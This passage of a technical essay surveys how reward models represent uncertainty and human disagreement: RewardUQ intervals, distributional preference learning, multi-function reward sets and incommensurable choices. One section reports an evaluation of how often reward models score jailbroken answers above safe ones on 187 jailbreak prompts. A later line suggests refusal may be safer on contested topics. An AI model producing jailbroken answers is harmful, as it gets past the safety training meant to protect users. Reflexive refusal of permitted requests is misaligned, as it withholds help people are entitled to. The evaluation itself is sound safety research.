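Suppose x scores 2 and y scores 1, which gives a 73% probability that x is the better reply. If each score could be off by 0.25, the probability lies between 62% and 82%, so x remains the favourite. If each could be off by 1, it lies between 27% and 95%, and either reply might be better. *RewardUQ* treats a prediction as confident only if the two scores' intervals don't overlap, which keeps the favourite's probability above 50%.

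The paper compares four methods:

- An ensemble of heads puts 20 small scoring networks on top of one fixed language model. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores.
- An ensemble of adapters trains eight sets of small changes to the language model itself and measures the spread in the same way.
- The dropout method derives a reply's score from how much preference training has raised the policy's probability of producing it. It switches off random parts of the network 20 times and measures how the score varies.
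- A Bayesian linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of the reply's features and estimates a distribution over the weights. Uncertainty is high for replies whose features varied little within the training pairs.

Two members of an ensemble could predict identical choices while their scores differ by a large constant. That difference is meaningless but could be mistaken for high uncertainty, so *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

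The researchers trained the methods on three data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from versions that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian head led in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on one training set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods that leave the language model fixed. Those two did much better when the language model had already learned to rate replies.

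Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match what people choose. When a model predicts 70%, for example, people should prefer the favoured reply about 70% of the time. For the two general-purpose models examined in detail (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), the average gap between predictions and choices was below 0.10 for every method, and the bounds were wrong by less than 0.01 on average. Across the wider set of models, the error in the bounds typically stayed below 0.04, although it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

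The small errors in the bounds are less impressive than they look, because the measure penalises a bound only when the true frequency falls outside it. An interval that allowed every probability from 0% to 100% would have no error at all. *RewardUQ* guards against this with a second measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

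Here T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, and the other 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36, or about 0.58. If it widened its intervals until no prediction was confident, the score would fall to zero.

Ensembles in particular call for caution, because in an earlier test the disagreement between their members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained a reference model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure the error on each pair exactly. The best rank correlation between disagreement and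 error was 0.36, although the combined predictions of ensembles trained on human labels were well calibrated.

Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble to choose which 4,096 comparisons to learn from, but this did no better than choosing at random. They suspect the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. *RewardUQ* addresses this with a second penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting point, but doesn't test whether the resulting intervals help choose data or train a policy.

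The intervals in *RewardUQ* leave out disagreement between people by design. The underlying model assumes that each reply has one true reward and attributes any remaining variation in people's choices to Bradley-Terry randomness. In the running example, half the judges prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. With enough comparisons, the interval for A would shrink almost to zero, even though the two groups would still be six points apart.

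### Learning how widely judgments spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect the variation that such intervals miss. The reward model returns a distribution of scores for each reply, meant to represent how the score changes with the person judging or the criterion applied.

In the mean-and-variance version, the model returns the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, the method draws one score for each reply and asks which is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

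P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Training minimises the average of −log P for the replies that people preferred. A lead of one point means a 92% chance of winning if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. The model can therefore explain a divided vote either by similar means or by wide distributions.

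The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the model assigns a probability to each. The chance that x beats y is the probability that x scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal distribution, this version can have a peak at each end, so it can represent a reply that half of people love and half hate.

Both versions draw the two scores independently, as if a different person had rated each reply. This is a weakness when the same person judges both. Given the means and standard deviations of the two groups' scores for A+ and A, the first formula predicts that 55% of people prefer A+, when everyone does.

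To measure how much hidden context affects a data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the explained-variance statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each reply's distribution).

An r² near 1 means that scores vary mainly because the replies differ, and an r² near 0 means that they vary mainly because of who judged or how. In the running example, the mean scores of the five replies have a variance of 0.34, and the average variance of scores within a reply is 5.65, so r² is about 0.06.

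The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some comparisons record which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, was not given the criterion for each comparison. In the original data, it could largely infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

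DPL detected the mixture in both versions, as r² was lower for the combined labels than for either set alone. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. There is no universal threshold for "too much hidden context", since 0.53 was the value for the combined labels in the first version and for harmlessness labels alone in the second. The categorical version was also trained with a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which may partly explain its lower values.

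The researchers then tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Each pair had one safe answer and one jailbroken answer, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken answer higher. They also measured how often the model agreed with people about which of two replies to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

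The risk-averse reading ranks each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, the value that 99% of the distribution lies above. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
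| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the risk-averse reading, which ranks answers by the low end of their score distributions. Without it, both versions of DPL ranked the jailbroken answer first more often than the ordinary single score did. With it, the categorical version ranked the jailbroken answer first in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with about 47 for the single score, though it lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. Jailbroken answers tend to be both helpful and harmful, so the model gives them wide distributions, which the risk-averse reading penalises.

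Training only on harmlessness labels worked even better against jailbreaks, but the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance. Developers could also train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this would be the direct way to avoid answers that are helpful but harmful. However, it requires a record of which criterion each annotator applied. DPL can be useful when that record doesn't exist, for example because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

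Risk aversion is a choice about how much weight to give different people. In the running example, ranking by the lower end of each interval would put D first with 5 and C second with 4, although C has the highest average. This assumes that the model recovered the intervals exactly, which comparisons alone may not allow. Ranking this way protects whichever group likes a reply least. That is sensible when a low score means a reply is dangerous, but harder to defend when it means some readers find the reply too long.

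### What later work adds

Other researchers have since adopted reward distributions, often to make policy training more cautious. *RewardUQ* lists three later systems, from 2024 and 2025, that also predict a mean and a variance. It explains that the added variance flattens the Bradley-Terry curve, so predicted preferences move towards 50% as the variance grows, whatever the gap between the means. But its experiments don't include these methods, so its calibration results don't show whether DPL's distributions have the right width.

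Lochab and Zhang found that modelling a distribution can improve the score itself. On a reward model benchmark, their method picked the less harmful of two replies 58.1% of the time, against 52.1% for the original model, and the more helpful one 53.0% of the time, against 48.6%. The estimated distributions were widest for open-ended chat, with an average variance of 3.14, compared with 1.58 for reasoning tasks. This fits the idea that people disagree more about open-ended replies, although a harder set of chat prompts had the lowest variance, at 1.18.

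These widths are weak evidence about human disagreement because Lochab and Zhang removed the roughly 25% of pairs in which the original reward model disagreed with the human label, then trained on the original model's scores with added noise. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but this filtering would have removed legitimate minority preferences too. The method also returns only the most likely score, so systems that use the reward model never receive the distribution.

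### One width, several causes

The main objection to intervals is that the same width can have different causes. Suppose a reward model returns [3, 7] for a reply. If the model has seen few similar replies, the developer should collect more comparisons. If one group scores the reply at 3 and another at 7, more comparisons won't help, and someone has to decide how to weigh the groups. If judges can't distinguish the reply from others a few points better or worse, the developer may have to accept a tie.

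Gleave and Irving encountered a version of this problem when choosing which comparisons to label. Picking pairs with a predicted preference probability close to 50% did no better than picking at random. They conjecture that this strategy selected many pairs on which human choices are inherently unpredictable, so each new label gave the model little information. In their data, this unpredictability varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that more data would remove.

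Forced choices are another cause. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. A model that fits a distribution to such answers could produce a wider one because of her conflict, but the width wouldn't distinguish conflict from carelessness.

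Defenders of intervals can reply that the solution is to model the causes separately. Liu and colleagues do this for two of them, limited data and differences in how reliably people choose. They assume that everyone shares one reward function r, but give each person a scale factor k that depends on their background:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(k × (r(x) − r(y))).

If one reply scores a point higher than another, a person has an 88% chance of choosing it when their scale factor, k, is 2, but only a 62% chance when k is 0.5. The researchers call k the person's rationality. Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward function and the scale factors, because the loss is convex in each when the other is fixed but not in both together. Not knowing the scale factors makes the confidence intervals for the rewards wider, but they still shrink as data accumulate.

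Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Compared with the baseline group, the estimated scale factor was 0.28 higher for participants aged 55 to 64 and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used a language model directly. The team then used the intervals to compare replies. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so they counted as tied. For two cocktail recipes, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, which counts as a clear win.

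The tie resembles one from Luce's threshold, since the method disregards any lead smaller than about 1.16 points in these two cases. But this threshold depends on the amount of data, not on how finely people can perceive differences, so with enough further comparisons even the small gap between the film reviews could become significant.

Liu and colleagues found a small benefit from choosing replies cautiously. For each of 805 prompts, they selected one of up to 128 candidate replies, either by the estimated score or by the lower end of its interval. A separate reward model then rated the selected replies. Those chosen by the lower end rated higher on average at all five candidate-pool sizes, by 1.7 to 5.7 points on averages of roughly 245 to 300. With three other selection methods that add a penalty to the score, using the lower end helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. The separate reward model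 also returns a single score, so these results don't show whether cautious selection serves people with conflicting preferences.

The shared reward function is a more serious limitation. In the running example, the two groups disagree about every pair except A+ against A and C against B. If participants' backgrounds revealed their group, the method could fit most of these choices by adopting group 1's ranking and giving group 2 a negative scale factor, but it would wrongly predict that group 2 prefers A to A+. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative factor as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". Group 2 chooses just as consistently as group 1 but has different preferences, which a model with one reward function can represent only as unreliability.

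## The case for a set of reward functions

If each group had its own reward function, a model could represent both groups as consistent. Supporters of sets argue that a reward model should keep these functions separate, rank one reply above another only when every function scores it higher, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. The theory behind this approach comes from economics.

### Utility without completeness

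In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory that drops completeness, a condition he found hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the gamble if the chances are swapped. Refusing to name the exact odds at which the preference changes doesn't seem irrational.

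Such a person still has a utility function, but in a weaker sense. Any option they prefer to another has a higher expected utility, but an option can have a higher expected utility without being preferred. The average scores in the running example work this way if we count only the preferences both groups share. Both groups prefer A+ to A and C to B, and the averages match both preferences. But C also has a higher average than A+, even though only group 2 prefers C to A+.

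Reproducing incomplete preferences exactly takes more than one function. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, did this with a list of utilities for each option, for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a version for gambles, which economists call lotteries. If a person's preferences meet the standard conditions apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

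lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. The theorem assumes that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite collection of replies meets. Finite sets of functions are also mathematically safer. Aumann (1964) published a correction to his earlier paper because one theorem was false as stated, but it holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.

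Lotteries matter because a policy is a lottery over replies. In the running example, no reply dominates D, which both groups score at 5. But a policy that sends A+ half the time and C the other half gives group 1 an average of 6.25 and group 2 an average of 5.75, so both do better than with D. Each time, though, one group gets a reply it likes less than D.

A set also removes the need for a common scale, because halving group 2's scores or adding 3 to them doesn't change which pairs the two groups agree about. A pair of functions can represent the judge who follows only the preferences both groups share, but no choice of intervals can.

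The preferences do not fully determine the functions in the set. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set is unique only in a particular sense. In the running example, adding the average of the two groups' scores as a third function does not change the preferences the set represents, because whenever both groups prefer one lottery to another, its average score is also higher. The number of functions is therefore a poor measure of how much conflict there is.

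### People, criteria and names

The reward functions in a set can represent different people or different criteria that one person cares about. If they represent people, each judge may find every choice easy, and the conflict appears only as disagreement between the judges' votes. If they represent criteria, a single judge hesitates between, say, a frank reply and a gentle one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the conflicts need different solutions. The hesitant judge could think harder about how much frankness matters to her, but one group can't settle by reflection how much weight another group deserves. Both kinds of conflict can occur together, and two groups that each care about two criteria would need four functions.

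Each reward function in a set can represent a coherent viewpoint rather than a fixed group of people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prefer this approach in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They point out that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. In their approach, a person might share a viewpoint on one topic but not on another.

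Developers can choose the functions in advance or infer them from comparisons. HelpSteer2, for example, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer could train one function on each. Everyone would then know what each function should measure and could check whether it does. Drago and colleagues, who learn several rewards from "incomparable" labels, similarly assume that the number of criteria is known, because the engineer only has to decide what judges should evaluate and tell them.

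Named criteria may leave out something that judges care about. Inferred functions avoid this problem, but someone has to decide how many to use. Drago and colleagues note that finding the smallest number that reproduces a given partial ranking is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Even deciding whether three functions are enough is NP-complete. In practice, a developer could try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts comparisons left out of training. Inferred functions also have no names, so a developer who finds that function 2 gives a reply a low score still has to work out why.

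### Priority orderings

A priority ordering keeps several reward functions but ranks them to settle conflicts. The second function matters only when two replies are equal on the first, the third only when they are also equal on the second, and so on. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors this kind of instruction for the final evaluation, telling them to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness.

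Strict priorities violate the continuity condition from the utility theorem. Someone who always puts truthfulness first would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of a less truthful reply, however much more helpful the other outcomes were. No single utility function can represent such preferences over gambles. Most people are probably less strict and would overlook a trivial difference in truthfulness.

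Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, built an early method for learning such orderings, with a threshold like Luce's for small differences. The probability that reply x is clearly better than reply y on function i is

P(x better on i) = σ(α_i × (r_i(x) − r_i(y) − δ_i)),

where δ_i is the threshold and α_i sets how consistently the judge applies it. The remaining probability, after subtracting the chances that x is better and that y is better, goes to "no clear difference". The model then adds up the ways in which x could win:

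P(x preferred to y) = sum over i of [P(x better on i) × P(no clear difference on every earlier function)].

Suppose a judge puts truthfulness before helpfulness, with δ = 1 and α = 4 for both, and reply x is 3 points less helpful than reply y. If x leads by 0.2 points on truthfulness, the judge will probably ignore the lead, and x wins 4% of the time. If x leads by 2 points, it wins 98% of the time.

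Earlier methods for learning priorities took a list of attributes as given and learned only their order. Hüyük and colleagues also learn the reward functions, along with the thresholds and consistency parameters, by gradient descent on ordinary comparisons. Their examples are inspired by cancer treatment, where an effective dose of radiation also damages healthy tissue, and organ transplants, where a good match competes with urgency and time on the waiting list. They treat a constraint as a special case in which staying within the limit is the first priority. This fits the instruction "as fast as possible within the safety limit", which the utility theorem's independence condition ruled out.

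Thresholds can produce cycles in a single judge's preferences. Suppose she prefers the more truthful of two replies, unless their truthfulness scores differ by less than 0.5, in which case she prefers the more helpful one. Three replies score 5, 4.6 and 4.2 on truthfulness and 1, 2 and 3 on helpfulness. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each pair differs by only 0.4 in truthfulness. But she prefers the first to the third, because they differ by 0.8. Neither a single score nor a rule that requires all the functions in a set to agree can represent this cycle.

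The method accepts conflicting answers from either one inconsistent judge or a population that disagrees. It can't distinguish these cases when the data are pooled, so the priorities it infers for a divided population might not match those of any member.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues treat a divided vote as something to reproduce, not something to resolve. They train a small ensemble of reward functions and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For replies x and y, let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x, and let q(x, y) be the total weight of the functions that score x higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

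average of (q(x, y) − p(x, y))² ≤ ε

over prompts and over pairs of replies written by the policy before preference training. If 70% of annotators prefer a reply, functions with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

Suppose again that group 1 makes up 55% of the judges in the running example. An ensemble with one function per group and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 has an error of zero. With equal weights, it would be off by 5 percentage points on each of the eight disputed pairs, for an error of 0.002.

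The definition requires several labels per pair but no record of who gave each one, so very different ensembles can be equally well calibrated. If the two groups are the same size, every disputed pair splits evenly, and the same votes could come from one group that ranks the replies A+, A, C, B, D and another that ranks them D, C, B, A+, A. Both real groups put D third, while in this alternative half the judges put it first and half put it last. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and look for any calibrated ensemble. They also acknowledge that, even if an ensemble is calibrated on pairs, the share of its functions that rank a reply first among several may not match the share of people who do. Guaranteeing that match would require richer data, such as rankings of more than two replies.

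For a single prompt with m possible replies, a perfectly calibrated ensemble requires at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, or 11 for five replies. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find such an ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, even when it is given the exact vote share for every pair of replies. Such an algorithm could be used to tell which sets of vote shares could come from a population of consistent judges. That would solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backwards.

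Approximate calibration takes few functions, since for any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, has an error of at most ε. In the proof, k annotators are picked at random, and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers x, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected error of a random sample is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample has an error no greater than that.

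The number of functions doesn't depend on how many people or prompts there are. Five are enough for a squared error of 0.05, and 25 are enough for 0.01, which correspond to typical errors of about 22 and 10 percentage points. The proof uses the annotators' true reward functions, which nobody can observe, so it shows that a good small ensemble exists but not how to train it.

**Removing outliers.** A calibrated ensemble could include a function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often the function disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They call it an outlier if this rate exceeds

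c × (the lowest rate any function could achieve) + (c + 1) × √ε,

where c is a number of at least 2. They prove that outliers have at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and that an ensemble without them has an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))². Suppose the best possible function disagrees with annotators 5% of the time, ε is 0.0001 and c is 11. Any function that disagrees more than 67% of the time is then an outlier. Such functions have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most about 0.012.

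The guarantee is much weaker for a divided population. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators choose the more popular reply, so even the best function disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time. No disagreement rate can exceed 100%, so c has to stay below 2.7 for any function to count as an outlier. The theorem's upper limit on the weight of outliers is then at least 59%. The guarantee is useful where people mostly agree, but a function that often disagrees with the majority may represent an unusual but harmless view.

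The practical method trains one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the share of annotators who prefer each reply, not just the majority's choice. The method then calculates the remaining error for each pair, p − q, and trains a second model to fit it. It adds this model to the ensemble, readjusts all the weights and repeats the process until the ensemble reaches a set size or stops improving on held-out data. Every reward model starts from the same language model, so training compute grows in proportion to the number of reward models.

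In the running example, the first model might learn group 1's ranking. It would prefer A+ to C with certainty, although only 55% of judges do, which leaves an error of −0.45. Training the next model on that error pushes it towards C, as group 2 would want. The formula works less well for unanimous pairs. Everyone prefers A+ to A, so the error is zero, but the new model fits it with σ(r(A+) − r(A)), which approaches zero only if the model strongly prefers A. Listing each pair in both orders would fix this, because the two pushes would cancel out.

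**Measured results.** Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on each of four data sets.

| Data set | Pairs | Source of labels | Average labels per pair | Average share for the more popular reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
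| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

The baseline for each ensemble was the best possible single reward, which always chooses the majority's favourite. On all four data sets, two to four functions were enough to achieve a lower calibration error than this baseline on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six functions. The errors are hard to reduce further because of sampling. With four annotators and an evenly divided population, chance variation in the votes adds 0.0625 to the measured error even for a perfect ensemble.

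The single reward in this comparison is easy to beat because it has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair, while Bradley-Terry scores can predict probabilities in between. In the running example with a 55% majority, the best single all-or-nothing reward has an error of 0.162, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores have an error of about 0.030, and the two-function ensemble with equal weights has an error of 0.002. Most of the improvement therefore comes from allowing intermediate probabilities. Halpern and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing reading by considering policy training. With only a weak penalty for drifting from its starting point, a policy trained on one score will almost always produce the higher-scoring reply, so how often it produces each reply doesn't match the probabilities the score predicts.

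The functions in each ensemble ranked replies differently, though the examples suggest that the differences are modest. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, one function's top-ranked reply emphasised spiritual guidance and another's emphasised the varied historical evidence, but all five replies shown were cautious and neutral. Developers can train a policy on each function, then offer users several replies, let them choose a policy or choose one for them at random. Halpern and colleagues add that matching the population's views is sometimes the wrong aim, and that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested issues.

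### Learning the functions first and naming them later

*MiCRo* (2025) combines inferred functions with a small amount of labelled data. It first learns several scoring heads from comparisons, then trains a router that weights the heads according to the user's context. In a mixture of this kind, the predicted probability is a weighted average of Bradley-Terry predictions:

P(x preferred to y) = sum over heads j of w_j × σ(r_j(x) − r_j(y)).

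Suppose two heads have learned the groups' scores exactly. With equal weights, the mixture predicts that 49.5% of judges prefer A+ to C. If the context suggests that the user belongs to group 2, the router might give that group's head 90% of the weight, which would lower the prediction to 10%.

The router needs only 50 examples with context labels for each attribute. The researchers tested it on RPR, a data set in which each comparison comes with the user's criterion. In one configuration, accuracy ranged from 63% to 92% across nine attributes and averaged 82%. Their heads also worked better than those of HyRe, an earlier method, when both adapted to a user at test time. This suggests that the first stage learns useful distinctions without labels that identify them.

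Routing helps when a user's context settles which function matters, but not when a user is torn between two criteria or a developer has to write one reply for both groups. Once the router puts nearly all the weight on one head, the reward model is again giving that user a single score.

### The cost of unanimity

The more functions a set contains, the fewer pairs it ranks. Suppose the functions are independent, so that each is equally likely to prefer either reply. Whatever the first function prefers, each of the others agrees with probability 1/2, so k functions rank a random pair unanimously with probability

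2^(1 − k).

The probability that independent reward functions all rank two replies the same way is 1/2 for two functions, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. Out of 128 candidate replies, two such functions leave about 5 undominated on average, three leave about 16 and ten leave about 119, so a set of ten would hardly narrow the choice.

Defenders reply that real preferences are correlated, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. How much this helps depends on the data. If every pair split 84 to 16, the average for Reddit TL;DR, ten randomly chosen annotators would all agree on about 17% of pairs, far more than the 1 in 512 expected of independent functions. If every pair split 63 to 37, as in MultiPref, they would all agree on only 1%. Groups with opposed tastes can also agree less often than independent ones. In the running example, the two groups agree on 2 of the 10 pairs,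 while two independent functions would agree on 5 on average.

Small sets can be enough. Two to four functions improved calibration in Halpern and colleagues' experiments, and the set doesn't have to include every extreme. Suppose the two columns of scores in the running example are one judge's criteria, and she is sure that the first deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. Her set then consists of the two weighted averages at those limits, not the raw criteria, and it ranks four pairs instead of two. Reply C now dominates A, B and D but is still unranked against A+.

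Another option is to require less than unanimity. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) includes a result, in the spirit of earlier work on coalitions, for preferences that need not be transitive. One lottery ranks above another if all the functions in at least one coalition agree. This rule ranks more pairs than unanimity does, but it can bring back majority cycles. For example, a cycle returns if any two of Condorcet's three judges count as a coalition.

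## What each output can say about a tradeoff

In the running example, both groups prefer reply A+ to A, but group 2 prefers B to A while group 1 prefers A to B. Replacing A with B is therefore a tradeoff, and replacing A with A+ is not. The three outputs differ in how well they distinguish these two replacements. We assume for now that the groups are the same size.

### The small-improvement test

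The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces similar reasoning about preferences to the 1950s and to Ronald de Sousa's discussion in 1974. The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument.

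Philosophers usually call options like the two careers incommensurable. Many reserve "incomparable" for the stronger claim that no positive value relation holds between the options.

In the running example, a pair of values per reply passes this test because it ranks A+ above A but leaves A+ and B unranked. A single score fails because it also ranks A+ above B. Ignoring small leads doesn't help, because A+ leads both A and B by half a point, so any threshold that leaves A+ and B unranked also leaves A+ and A unranked. Bradley-Terry scores have the same problem. Every judge prefers A+ to A and half of them prefer A+ to B, but the best-fitting scores predict a 70% preference for A+ in both cases.

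*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) extends this objection to systems that maximise one number in general. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are an ethical judgment. Such a planner can score two paths as equally good, but it has no way to represent the choice between them as hard.

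Wang argues that listing the undominated options doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a shopper can have 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether the shopper finds them equally good or can't rank them. The same objection applies to a carelessly chosen set of reward functions. Imagine that the two columns of scores in the running example are one judge's criteria, and that she will always trade a point on one for a point on the other. She finds A and B equally good and prefers A+ to B, but a set made up of the two columns leaves both pairs unranked. A set that represents her should contain only the average of the two columns.

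Wang suggests using a group of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and counting one option as better only when every model agrees. Wang draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury in which each juror has one permissible ranking. Wang offers this as a concept and doesn't test it.

The choice of functions also determines how much A's scores must improve before A ranks above B. If a judge is sure only that the first criterion deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, adding half a point to both of A's scores leaves A and B unranked, but adding a full point puts A ahead. If the functions are the two groups' raw scores, A needs five more points from each group.

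### What an interval leaves out

Intervals don't come with a ranking, so someone has to choose a rule for comparing them. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed that one item is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. The same rule defines Fishburn's interval orders. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, calls it the Range Rule and rejects it.

In the running example, Gert's rule ranks no pair, not even A+ over A, because all five intervals contain 5 and therefore overlap. Reply A's interval is [2, 8], so both groups would have to raise their scores for it by more than six points before the rule counted the change as an improvement. The rule also never treats two items as equally good, because it treats items with overlapping intervals as neither better, worse nor equally good.

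A looser rule puts one reply above another if both ends of its interval are higher. This rule passes the small-improvement test. It ranks A+ above A and leaves A+ and B unranked, because A+ has the higher upper end and B has the higher lower end. But it also ranks C, with [4, 9], above A+, with [2.5, 8.5], although group 1 scores A+ at 8.5 and C at 4. The lower end for C comes from group 1 and the lower end for A+ comes from group 2, so comparing them doesn't show which reply either group prefers.

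No rule that uses only intervals can fix this. A sixth reply with the scores (2.5, 8.5) would have the same interval and average as A+. A+ is better than A for both groups, while the sixth reply is 5.5 points worse than A for group 1 and 6.5 points better for group 2. Because their intervals are identical, any such rule must treat A+ and the sixth reply alike.

An unlabelled set of numbers has the same fault, since {2.5, 8.5} doesn't show which group gave which value. With three or more values, it keeps more information than an interval. For example, {2, 2, 8} and {2, 8, 8} both have the interval [2, 8], but most people dislike the first reply and most like the second. A reward distribution also keeps these proportions. But if a model draws each reply's score independently, then even with the exact distributions in the running example it predicts that 75% of judges prefer A+ to A and 75%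 prefer C to A+. The true shares are 100% and 50%.

Dropping the labels can be defensible when the values represent benefits to different groups of people. An impartial official who cares how well the best-served and worst-served groups do, but not which groups they are, could reasonably rank C above A+. Dropping them makes less sense when the values are one judge's scores for truthfulness and kindness, because she cares which score is which.

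Chang's objection also applies to rules other than Gert's. She argues that, under reasonable assumptions, only one way of comparing intervals could allow for the cases that interest her, and that this method implies a further condition we might well reject. If we do, no reasonable interval model can represent those cases. She gives a mathematical proof in an appendix.

### Points that mean the same thing

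The impartial official needs to know that a point from group 1 is worth the same as a point from group 2. So does anyone who averages the groups' scores or puts them into one interval. Unanimity doesn't require this, because it only compares scores from the same group.

Changing the scale of one group's scores can change an interval ranking. If group 2 halves all its scores, the interval for C becomes [4, 4.5] and the one for A+ becomes [1.25, 8.5], so the looser rule no longer ranks them. B's interval becomes [3, 3.5], so the Range Rule, which ranked nothing before, now puts C above B. If group 2 instead adds 10 to all its scores, its score is always the upper end of the interval and group 1's is the lower end, so the looser rule gives exactly the same ranking as unanimity. This happens even though each group still prefers the same replies and the starting point of group 2's scale is arbitrary.

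Each function's ranking of the replies is enough to check whether all the functions prefer one single reply to another, but not to compare policies that mix replies. On the original scores, both groups prefer a policy that sends A+ half the time and C the other half to one that always sends D. If group 2's score for D were 6 instead of 5, group 2 would still rank the five replies in the same order, but it would prefer D to the mixture, which gives it an average of 5.75. A set of reward functions therefore has to get the spacing between scores right within each function, but the functions don't need a common scale.

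### Agreement can't go round in circles

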